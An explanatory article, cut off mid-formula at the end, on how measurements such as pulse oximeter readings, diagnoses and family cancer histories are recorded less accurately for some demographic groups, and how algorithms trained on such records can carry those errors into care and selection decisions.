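# Unequal measurement quality across demographic groups in medical records and academic grades

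## How a record can be less accurate for one group, and what an algorithm makes of it

Hospitals and schools record measurements and judgements about people, such as blood oxygen readings, diagnoses and essay marks. These records are often more accurate for some groups than for others. Algorithms that learn from the records, or take them as inputs, can carry the difference into decisions about care, grades and admission. For example, a pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a fingertip. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five oximeter models with blood samples from 903 intensive care patients in England. At the same blood oxygen level, the clips read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

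In that comparison, the actual oxygen in a patient's blood is the *true value*, the quantity the record is meant to capture. The analysed blood sample is the *reference standard*, a more trustworthy measurement used to check the record. A *feature* is a recorded fact about a person that an algorithm uses as an input, such as an oximeter reading. A *label* is the recorded outcome or judgement that an algorithm learns to predict, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Features and labels are often *proxies*, which are easy to record and stand in for what one wants to know. For example, spending on care may be a proxy for illness.

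School work has no equivalent of the blood sample. The nearest thing is often blind marking, in which the marker does not know who the student is, but a blind mark is still a judgement. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that people who build algorithms tend to treat the recorded stand-in as if it were the thing it is meant to measure. They think much of the unfairness comes from overlooking the gap between the two.

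### How records go wrong unequally

*Systematic error* makes a group's records too high or too low on average. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from earlier research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men are more likely to do so and exaggerate by more. *Noise* scatters records around the true value with no consistent direction, as when a ruler slips a little each time. Averaging many measurements reduces noise but doesn't remove systematic error, so averaging a hundred reports from a man who overstates his height would still give too high a figure.

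Statisticians call measurement error *differential* when its size, direction or frequency differs between groups. If everybody on the website added two centimetres to their height, the ranking of heights would not change. But men add more than women, so the reported heights overstate the average difference between them.

Some test results are missing from medical records because nobody ordered the test. Labels that exist only for people on whom someone decided to act are called *selective labels*. Whoever builds a model must decide how to treat the missing results. Dropping patients without results leaves a sample shaped by doctors' decisions, while counting those patients as healthy gives them a negative result for a test they never had. If doctors order the test less readily for one group, either choice can distort the results more for that group.

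A proxy can also mean different things in different groups, even when it is recorded correctly. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine a factory where managers watch some workers more closely than others. The managers log a larger share of the closely watched workers' mistakes, so ten logged mistakes suggest less carelessness in those workers than in the others.

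These problems need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds more women's files, but his model still seldom rates them as suitable, because it learns from ratings that people gave, and those in the new files are skewed in the same way as the old ones.

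### What noise does to a score

Write X for the recorded score, T for the true value, b for the systematic error of the person's group and e for the noise:

X = T + b + e

The noise averages zero in every group, but its variance (a measure of spread) can differ between groups, and so can b. Set b to zero for now. How far one should believe a score then depends on its *reliability*, the share of the variation in recorded scores that comes from variation in the true values:

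reliability = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of e)

If true values and noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and neither depends on the other, the best estimate of a person's true value is

estimate = group mean + reliability × (X − group mean)

Suppose two groups both average 50, with a reliability of 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other. Someone in the reliably measured group who scores 70 gets an estimate of 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68. Someone in the noisily measured group with the same score gets 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62. The formula moves scores towards the mean because more people have true values near 50 than far above it, so a recorded 70 is more often a lower true value raised by error than a higher one lowered by error. The adjustment is larger when the scores contain more error. Low scores move up for the same reason, so a recorded 30 becomes 32 in the reliably measured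 group and 38 in the noisily measured one.

The idea comes from labour economics. Edmund Phelps proposed in 1972 that an employer who cannot see skill directly will weigh a job applicant's test score together with the average of the applicant's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated his model with the estimate above and disputed much of it. For most of his article, Phelps had assumed equal noise but a wider spread of skill among black workers, which makes the test more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this unappealing and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American college admissions, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, list equal skill with unequal noise as the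 second of Phelps's two cases and trace several later models to it.

Phelps considered unequal noise discriminatory because two people from different groups with the same score get different pay. Aigner and Cain disagreed, arguing that low scorers in the noisier group gain what its high scorers lose, and that both groups earn the same on average if employers pay people their estimated skill. They wanted to reserve the word "discrimination" for cases where groups of equal ability receive unequal average pay, which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) calls "group-level" statistical discrimination.

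The arithmetic supports Aigner and Cain on the averages, but it also shows that the noisier test underrates skilled people more. Among people whose true value is 70, estimates average 68 in the reliably measured group and 62 in the noisily measured one. Such a person in the noisier group can expect to lose eight points because the test is poor, and a weaker member's gain of eight points does not compensate her.

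Aigner and Cain also looked for ways that noise could lower a whole group's pay. One was employers' dislike of risk. After the test, the remaining uncertainty about a person's skill is (1 − reliability) × the variance of T, which is 10% of the original variance at a reliability of 0.9 and 40% at 0.6. An employer who dislikes uncertainty will therefore offer less to the group with the less reliable test. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain much of the actual pay gap, partly because large firms can absorb such risks. The other way was a cut-off, which is more directly relevant to admissions and medical care.

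### Where the cut-off lies

In this example, both groups still have a mean of 50, and their true values have a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the share of each group that clears a high cut-off of 65 and a low cut-off of 40, depending on what the selector looks at.

| What the selector compares with the cut-off | Cut-off | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 65 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
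| Raw scores | 65 | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Best estimates | 65 | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| True values | 40 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Raw scores | 40 | 82.9% | 78.1% |
| Best estimates | 40 | 85.4% | 90.2% |

With raw scores and a high cut-off, noise helps the noisier group because it spreads the scores out and puts more of them above the cut-off. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves this for any single cut-off that admits fewer than half of the candidates, given equal true distributions. Using best estimates reverses the result, because the formula pulls the noisier group's estimates towards 50 and few of them reach 65. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports a matching finding from earlier work: a decision-maker who uses best estimates under-selects the noisier group when places go to fewer than half of the candidates. Aigner and Cain describe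 the extreme case of a test that is perfect for white applicants and worthless for black ones. An employer who hires only people with above-average estimates then takes half of the white applicants and none of the black ones, even without prejudice. Fang and Moro describe a related model by Cornell and Welch, in which the better-measured group becomes almost certain to fill every post as the number of applicants per post grows.

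A low cut-off reverses all of these effects, as the lower half of the table shows. Knowing that a group's records are noisier is therefore not enough to predict whether the group will fare better or worse.

Noisy measurement can raise a group's overall pass rate while lowering the pass rate of its deserving members. Under the raw cut-off of 65, a person with a true value of 75 passes 99.9% of the time in the reliably measured group and 89% of the time in the noisily measured one. For a person with a true value of 55, the rates are 0.1% and 11%. The noisily measured group has the higher overall pass rate only because about twenty times as many people have true values near 55 as near 75.

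The best estimate uses the group's mean and reliability, so whoever computes it has to know the person's group. In medicine, letting a prediction depend on a patient's recorded race is called *race adjustment*. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that the disparity can persist even when the decision-maker doesn't see group membership, and that reducing the uncertainty shrinks it.

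Hiding group membership from an algorithm can create a disparity even when the noise is equal. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features can produce unequal prediction errors if the groups' distributions differ. Suppose true values average 60 in one group and 40 in the other, and an algorithm that cannot tell the groups apart pulls every score a fifth of the way towards the overall mean of 50. Its estimates will average 58 for the first group and 42 for the second, which puts the higher-scoring group at a disadvantage because its scores are 2 points too low on average, while the other group's are 2 points too high.

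Aigner and Cain dismissed the systematic error, b, in a footnote, arguing that if a test understates one group's skill by a constant amount, the employer can add that amount back and lose nothing. This works if the employer knows the amount. An algorithm that sees group membership can learn it too, but only if its labels are trustworthy enough to show that people in this group do better than their scores suggest.

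### When the label carries the error

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. Doctors have recorded a diagnosis for 180 of the ill people in the well-recorded group and 120 in the under-recorded group. No healthy person in either group has a diagnosis. An algorithm that learns the recorded rates will predict a risk of 18% for the well-recorded group and 12% for the under-recorded group, although the true figure is 20% in both.

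Suppose an auditor now tests the algorithm for *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome is recorded. The algorithm passes in both groups because its predictions, 18% in the well-recorded group and 12% in the under-recorded one, match the recorded rates. An algorithm that predicted the true risk of 20% for everyone would fail, because the auditor would conclude that it overstated the risk by two percentage points in the first group and eight in the second.

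The *false negative rate*, the share of people with a condition whom a test or model fails to identify, misleads in the same way. Suppose a model flags exactly the people with a diagnosis on file. Its false negative rate calculated from the files is zero in both groups, but it actually misses 20 of 200 ill people in the well-recorded group (10%) and 80 of 200 in the under-recorded group (40%).

This is *label bias*, in which the relation between the label and the true outcome differs between groups. (*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for any outcome observed only with error.) According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), the popular measures of fairness, including calibration, assume that the labels are true, and papers often concede that the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. *Fairness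 Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) offers a partial solution, using scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers can test those scores only against rearrests, so the paper asks how much label error would overturn the test's result. Similarly, in the worked example, the gap between 18% and 12% disappears if illness is recorded two-thirds as often in the under-recorded group as in the other, and a doctor may be able to say whether that is plausible.

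Diabetes is a real example. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used an American health survey that gave everyone a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. They trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, then compared its predictions with a fuller label that counted either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to doctors is part of the reason. This fits the pattern, but the comparison doesn't test it.

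Including race as a feature did not help that model. But when the same researchers trained on the fuller label, adding race removed errors. Without race, a predicted risk of 1% corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.5% among White people and 1.6% among Asian people. Whether race adjustment makes predictions better or worse therefore depends a good deal on the label, because a model trained on a biased label can use race to learn differences in who gets a diagnosis rather than real differences in risk. In the worked example, an algorithm that could not distinguish the groups would predict 15% for both (300 recorded cases among 2,000 people). That is still too low, but it is closer to the truth for the under-recorded group than 12% is.

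In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence by deliberately damaging the training data in five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, up to all of them. In others they changed a share of that group's positive labels to negative, or strengthened the features that reveal group membership, which they call proxies. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the researchers had expected from the literature, while wrong labels combined with stronger proxies did far more. However, they had to treat each dataset's original labels as true, and some of those, such as criminal reoffending, are themselves doubtful records.

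Label bias can also be a reason not to give a model every available feature. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as a feature will therefore give a higher risk score to the person who probably poses less risk. The same problem could arise in medicine. If two patients have equally short lists of diagnoses, the one who seldom sees a doctor probably has more undetected illness, but the one who goes every month will probably get the next diagnosis.

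If, with the other features held fixed, a feature correlates one way with the label and the opposite way with the true outcome, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome, at least for models in which the feature enters linearly. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, adding features generally helps. Analysts can compute a feature's correlation with the label, but they usually lack the true outcome, so in practice their decision to include the feature rests on an assumption about how the records were produced.

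### From a record to a person

To show that a record's lower accuracy for one group harms people through an algorithm, researchers have to establish three links, each with its own evidence.

- **Unequal recording.** The error has to differ between groups. A gap in the records alone can't show this, because the true values may differ too. The best evidence is a reference standard that works equally well for everyone.
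- **An effect on the algorithm's output.** A model may give a skewed feature almost no weight, or may have learned to offset the skew. The direct test is to run it with the faulty record and with a better one and compare the predictions or grades.
- **An effect on people.** Somebody has to act on the output, and act differently because of the error. If a clinic invites everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the under-recorded group in the worked example gets its invitations in spite of the wrong prediction. Move the cut-off to 15% and the clinic invites none of them, including the 80 ill people who have no diagnosis.

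## Blood oxygen readings and skin tone

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes colour when it takes up oxygen. A pulse oximeter uses this colour change to estimate *oxygen saturation*, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The device clips onto a fingertip. One side shines red light (wavelength about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940 nanometres) through the finger, and a sensor on the other side measures how much of each gets through. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more of the red light than haemoglobin with oxygen does. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared light, but the difference is smaller.

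Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but the amount hardly changes from moment to moment, whereas each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the arteries and briefly dims the light. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

A high R means that a lot of the arterial haemoglobin lacks oxygen. To turn R into a percentage, the device uses a calibration curve, which manufacturers get by lowering the oxygen of healthy volunteers and taking blood samples along the way. A common textbook approximation to the curve is

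saturation (%) = 110 − 25 × R

so an R of 0.6 gives a reading of 95%, and an R of 0.8 gives 90%.

Skin pigment would not affect the reading if the oximeter's red light had a single wavelength. If melanin, the pigment in skin, blocked half of that light, it would halve both the pulsing part and the steady part, and R would stay the same. But the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in ordinary oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more at the shorter end. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. This makes R too low and the reading too high. For example, if R should be 0.80 but is measured as 0.76, the oximeter shows 91% instead of 90%. The error should grow as oxygen falls, because there is more oxygen-free haemoglobin for the device to underestimate.

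In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) used computer simulations to study how skin tone affects blood oxygen readings. The calibration curve depended on the amount of melanin with LEDs but not with single-wavelength lasers.

### How often the clips miss low oxygen

John Feiner and colleagues reported in 2007 that dark skin made oximeters less accurate at low saturations. The finding got little attention until 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published a letter, "Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement", in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They searched the records of two groups of seriously ill adults for patients whose oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96% while a blood sample showed less than 88%. This happened almost three times as often to Black patients as to White ones, according to the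 summary in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021). Sjoding's team had no measurements of skin colour, so they used recorded race as a proxy.

The English study of 903 intensive care patients, known as EXAKT, measured skin colour directly. Martin and colleagues tested five cheap models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service had supplied to people with covid-19 for home use. The patients were on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. When staff were about to take a routine arterial blood sample, they put two of the oximeters on fingers of the same hand and recorded the readings once they had settled. The 5,656 blood samples gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. Staff also took four readings from the back of each patient's hand with a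 spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures the colour of reflected light. The researchers deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain, including 150 patients in the darkest category, compared with 111 in the two lightest.

All five models read too high when blood oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Dark skin raised every reading by 0.6 to 1.5 points, which made the clips less accurate for patients with low blood oxygen and, if anything, more accurate for patients with high blood oxygen.

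The NHS had told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less. Martin and colleagues therefore counted how often a clip showed more than 94% when the blood sample showed 92% or less. Across models, this false negative rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. The gap between dark and light skin was 5.3 percentage points for one model and 35.3 for another. False alarms were rarer on dark skin.

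### How a gap of one point becomes a gap of thirty

This can happen with two hypothetical clips, tested on people whose true saturation is 91%. Readings from both have a standard deviation of 2 points and average 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin. The clips differ only in that one tends to read low and the other high.

| Hypothetical clip | Skin | Average reading | Readings above 94% | ARMS |
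|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to read low | Light | 90.0% | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| Tends to read low | Dark | 91.5% | 10.6% | 2.1 |
| Tends to read high | Light | 92.0% | 15.9% | 2.2 |
| Tends to read high | Dark | 93.5% | 40.1% | 3.2 |

The same shift of 1.5 points raises the first clip's miss rate by 8 points and the second's by 24. On dark skin, the second clip's average is only half a point below the alarm line, so ordinary scatter puts many readings above it. Martin and colleagues also found that the real devices that tended to read high had the most misses.

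The last column is the *accuracy root mean square*, or ARMS, which is the figure manufacturers quote. To calculate it, testers take the difference between each clip reading and its blood sample, square the differences, average them and take the square root. It combines the systematic error and the noise:

ARMS² = (systematic error)² + (standard deviation of the noise)²

ARMS squares each error, so a reading one point too high counts the same as one a point too low, although only the first can hide a lack of oxygen. On dark skin, the clip that tends to read low misses more than four times as many cases as on light skin, yet its ARMS is slightly better. The other clip's ARMS is worse on dark skin at this saturation, but testers pool readings from all saturations, and the upward shift improves ARMS at the high end, where real clips read low. In EXAKT most of the ARMS came from noise, and Martin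 and colleagues found no consistent relation between it and skin tone. The current international standard for oximeters uses no other accuracy measure, requires tests on only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone.

### How much of the racial gap is pigment?

Race in a hospital record reflects more than skin colour, and blood oxygen is harder to measure in sick people. When blood pressure is low or drugs have narrowed the blood vessels, less blood reaches the fingers and the pulsing signal weakens. EquiOx, another study of critically ill patients, found that oximeter readings were much less certain in these patients than in the healthy volunteers in validation studies, according to the American College of Cardiology (2025). If Black patients in a hospital's records are sicker when staff take their blood, some of the racial gap would exist even if melanin had no effect. In 2022,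 an expert panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought that poor circulation and other factors explained part of the difference, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

The Black and White patients whose blood was sampled may also have differed in how sick they were. Wong and colleagues used five American databases and found that staff had drawn arterial blood in 5.6% of White patients' hospital encounters and 2.8% of Black patients', despite similar scores for organ failure. If doctors have a higher threshold for sampling Black patients, the Black patients they do sample may be sicker in ways the scores don't capture. Wong and colleagues defined hidden low oxygen as a blood value below 88% with a clip reading of 88% or more, and found it in 6.8% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients. This ratio is much smaller than Sjoding's, though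 the definition is also broader. At the same clip reading, Black patients' blood values were also more spread out. This spread can produce missed cases even without a shift in the average, and it could come from illness as easily as from pigment.

Still, the differences in blood oxygen at a given reading remained after Wong and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and organ failure (they had organ failure scores for about half of the encounters). The better evidence for an effect of pigment comes from healthy people, because serious illness can't explain their results. Martin and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which healthy volunteers breathed low-oxygen gas while wearing 11 different oximeters, nine of which performed worse on the darkest skin. Clinical studies have been less consistent. Before EXAKT, one of the two largest prospective studies had found a greater error on darker skin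 among 394 intensive care patients, and the other had found no effect among 400 hospital patients. Both relied on a person's judgement of skin colour.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. Earlier work found that poor circulation makes the pigment error larger. Martin and colleagues could not adjust for circulation, and they warn that the gaps they measured may therefore be larger than those in people using the clips at home. The effect of pigment seems well established, but attributing the whole racial gap in hospital records to it would be a mistake.

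### The reading as a feature in a prediction model

Hospitals feed oximeter readings into models that predict which patients will deteriorate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether errors in those readings affect the predictions. They used 163,396 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements, taken no more than five minutes apart, from 34,252 patients in American intensive care units. They trained each model twice on the same patients, with the same settings and other features, once with the oximeter readings and once with the blood measurements. The models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital, and two measures of organ failure over the next 24 hours.

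For deaths, the researchers report *recall*, the share of patients who died whom the model had flagged. Among patients whose clip read at least 3 points too high, recall was 0.63 with the blood value and 0.59 with the clip, so the clip version missed 41% of those deaths instead of 37%. Where the clip read too low, the clip version had the higher recall. Where the clip read too high, the clip version had higher overall accuracy than the blood version despite its lower recall, because most patients survive and a model that is too optimistic classifies more of them correctly. A hospital that checked only accuracy would have preferred the version that missed more deaths.

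Some loss of recall was almost certain, because the researchers selected patients whose readings were falsely reassuring and then tested whether those readings led the model to underestimate risk. The experiment adds an estimate of the loss, which was modest, probably because the model also had other information, such as breathing rate, blood tests and existing organ failure scores. Doctors normally calculate the respiratory part of those scores from a blood gas test, so even the version of the model that used clip readings probably had some information from the more accurate test. The NHS's 94% rule used only the reading, which helps to explain why Martin and colleagues found a much larger effect.

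The drop in recall from 0.63 to 0.59 compares two versions of a model on patients of every race who had one kind of error, so it also doesn't measure a gap between races. For Black patients as a group, Martins and colleagues found no statistically significant loss, possibly because the effect was too small to detect. If 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients had readings at least 3 points too high, and recall fell by 0.04 only for those patients, it would fall by 0.012 among all Black patients and 0.008 among all White patients. That difference of 0.004 would be very hard to detect in a dataset where 589 Black patients died.

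The choice of patients also limits the result. The comparison needs a blood value, so it leaves out everyone whose doctors never ordered the test. This resembles the problem of selective labels, except that here the reference standard is missing. A falsely normal reading gives the doctor less reason to order a blood test, so the patients whom the error harms most may be the least likely to appear in the data. And since doctors had drawn Black patients' blood half as often in Wong and colleagues' data, which overlap with these, the sampled patients may not represent the two groups equally well. The sampled patients' doctors had also seen the blood result and could act on it, which may have prevented some of the deaths that a false reading would otherwise have caused. This experiment cannot measure the effect on unsampled patients, which could well be larger.

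### The reading as part of a diagnosis

In sleep apnoea, a person's breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during the night. The oximeter reading helps to define the diagnosis, so an error in the reading can make the diagnosis wrong. Under one common rule, a partial blockage counts only if airflow drops by at least 30% and oxygen saturation then falls by at least 4 points. The alternative rule accepts a fall of 3 points or a brief awakening on the brain-wave recording. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare, Medicaid and many other American payers accept only the 4-point rule.

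A clip that reads too high tends to have a larger error as oxygen drops, so it tends to understate falls in saturation. A constant error would leave the size of a fall unchanged. Suppose a clip reads 0.5 points too high at a true 95% and 1.3 points too high at a true 91%. A real fall of 4 points then appears as a fall of 3.2 points, from 95.5% to 92.3%, which is too small for the event to count.

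Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, looked for such losses in two large American cohorts (Healthcare in Europe, *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). Among breathing events identified from airflow alone, the share that also met the 4-point rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity by how the heart rate responded, which doesn't depend on the oximeter's oxygen reading, they found no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with later cardiovascular disease or death in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association with either outcome.

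That last result is the most informative, because a good measure of severity should be related to what happens to people afterwards. But the heart-rate score is also a proxy, not a reference standard, and nobody drew arterial blood from the sleepers to check the clip's readings. Black participants' oxygen might really have fallen less for the same loss of airflow, for instance because their breathing events were shorter. The comparison by race also can't separate the effect of skin pigment from everything else that differs between the groups.

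Subramanian and colleagues found that the effect of switching between the 3-point and 4-point rules on diagnoses differed by sex but not by race. This is weaker evidence against a pigment effect than it sounds, because both rules use the oximeter. If oximeter error caused Black patients' events to be missed under both rules, the effect of switching could still be the same across races.

Doctors usually call sleep apnoea moderate at 15 or more events an hour. If the Boston group is right, a Black patient with the same breathing as a White patient who has 18 qualifying events an hour would have about 14 and fall below that threshold. An algorithm trained on such scores would learn to classify the Black patient's illness as mild. Ali Azarbarzin, who led the study, does not want different diagnostic thresholds by race and says the measurement should be accurate for everyone.

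### Better devices and the rules for testing them

Correcting the clips' readings by recorded race is also unattractive, because skin tone varies widely within every racial group, the error differs between clip models, and no fixed correction removes noise. *Race adjustment* is a broader question in medicine, but *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) argues against it for this device.

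Changing the light source would address the proposed cause. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, argue that single-wavelength light could minimise the misses due to melanin, and that these misses also affect White patients, who have some melanin. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the pigment error was evident in the LED oximeters but not in the laser one. This agrees with the simulations, but a pilot can't establish how such a device would perform on large numbers of very sick patients.

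Regulators have moved slowly. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test new oximeters on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone bands. The root-mean-square error (ARMS) should be under 3%. The guidance also introduces a limit on the difference in average error between skin tones, which should be under 1.5 points at saturations above 85% and under 3.5 points at lower ones. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers check oximeters already on the market for unequal performance, and it plans to publish a list of devices labelled as performing equally.

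Martin and colleagues think the limit is too loose. A gap of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found in the five home models, and gaps of that size occurred alongside large differences in missed cases. Manufacturers would have to show statistically that the gap is under the limit, so a device with a gap of 1.5 points would fail, but one with a gap of about 1 point could pass. The tests would also use healthy people, whose circulation is better than many patients'.

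FDA's oximeter guidance is not yet final, and it would not be binding. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's plan for that year, listed it only as "under construction". The agency published its plans for the following year on October 1, 2026. Finishing the guidance is now a second-tier priority, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), so the agency will publish it if resources permit. Britain's medical devices regulator does not approve oximeters directly. It expects them to meet the international standard, which is under revision, but does not require it.

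Manufacturers are advertising improvements. Medtronic says it designed its new Nell-EQ processor to support more consistent readings across skin tones, and Masimo (2026) calls its smartSET technology a "breakthrough". Both have FDA clearance, which means the agency considers them substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. This clearance doesn't certify equal performance on dark and light skin.

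Philips reports an ARMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for its new clip, according to Pennic (2026) in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. This is well within the FDA's proposed limit of 3%. But a clip that read on average 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin, with a scatter of 1.4 points, would also have an ARMS of 1.6% for each group. Its readings would differ by an average of 1.5 points between the two groups, as much as those of the worst model in EXAKT. Philips would have to publish the average error for each skin tone separately to rule this out.

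## Family history of cancer in medical records

A family history of cancer lists the patient's relatives who have had the disease. People with an affected parent, brother or sister have a higher risk of many cancers, so doctors often screen them earlier or more often and may offer them genetic tests. The information passes through several people before it reaches the record. A doctor must have diagnosed the relative, the patient must know about the diagnosis and describe it correctly, and someone at the clinic must ask about it and write the answer where software can find it.

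*Barriers and facilitators of cancer genetic risk screening at community-based organizations* quotes staff of groups that serve Latinas on why family histories of cancer can be incomplete. One said that some clients come from countries where people go to hospital only to die, which makes it hard to find out what a relative had. Another said that families sometimes hide a cancer. Clients can also overstate their family history. One woman reported an aunt who had breast cancer before the age of 50, but the "aunt" was her mother's cousin, and the genetic counselling ended without a recommendation for testing.

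### What two health systems had on file

*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) uses the electronic records of 522,105 patients aged 25 to 60 at University of Utah Health and NYU Langone Health in New York. All had seen a primary care doctor in the previous three years. The table shows the share of patients with any family history of cancer on file.

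| Patients | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 34% |
| Black | 17% | 24% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 27% | 24% |
| English-speaking | 40% | 31% |
| Spanish-speaking | 18% | 15% |
| Women | 43% | 35% |
| Men | 31% | 23% |

Some of these gaps could be real, since cancer may be more common in some groups' families. But men and women come from the same families, so on average they should have about equally many relatives with cancer. The 12-point gap between them must come almost entirely from what patients know, what clinics ask and what staff write down. That argument doesn't work for race or language, where the best evidence is that records also differ in whether they contain a family history of any disease. In Utah, 71% of White patients had a family history on record, compared with 54% of Black patients. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues could not tell at which step the information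 got lost. They also searched only the structured fields, so a history that a doctor typed into a free-text note counted as missing.

The entries also lacked detail. Only about 1% of them in Utah and 2% in New York gave the relative's age at diagnosis. Age matters because both systems use a tool called GARDE, which searches the files for patients who should have a genetic evaluation. One of its rules selects patients with a parent, sibling or second-degree relative who had breast cancer before the age of 45. That rule can't select a patient whose file lists a mother's breast cancer without her age at diagnosis. Other rules don't require an age, such as the one for ovarian or pancreatic cancer. GARDE selected about 5% of patients in Utah and 6% in New York, and those patients were more often White, non-Hispanic, female and English-speaking than the patients whose files it searched.

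*Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* (Harris, Bather and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in the same two systems, found no sign that incomplete records affected selection differently by race or sex. It compared results from complete records with results after *multiple imputation*, which fills gaps several times with plausible values and averages the results. However, it imputed patients' missing age, sex, language and race, not missing facts about relatives. It also excluded everyone with no family history of cancer on file, which was 61% of patients in Utah and 73% in New York. If unequal recording keeps people from being selected, most of the people affected are probably in the excluded group.

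Even among the patients who remained, Spanish speakers in New York were 45% less likely than English speakers to meet GARDE's rules, after adjustment for the number and detail of their entries, and those in Utah were 17% less likely. Patients whose files gave an age at diagnosis were 3.5 times as likely to meet the rules in Utah and 2.3 times as likely in New York, but doctors may be more likely to record the age when it is strikingly young.

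### Two models of colorectal cancer risk

Neither study followed patients to see who developed cancer, so neither can show whether a missing history hides a cancer risk. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) uses follow-up data from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited people between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centres in twelve southeastern American states. The sample was 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer.

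A survey asked all participants whether their parents, brothers or sisters had had cancer, and of what type. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported colorectal cancer in the family and 7.2% did not know whether relatives had had cancer, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Yet slightly more Black participants developed colorectal cancer over ten years (1.5%, compared with 1.3%). Everyone was asked the same questions, so unequal asking can't explain the difference in reported family history. Clinic records may well be worse, because some patients are never asked.

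Zink and colleagues then built two models of ten-year risk. Both are logistic regressions, which predict the logarithm of the odds of cancer (the odds are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it). The race-blind model is

log-odds = a + b × history + c × other features

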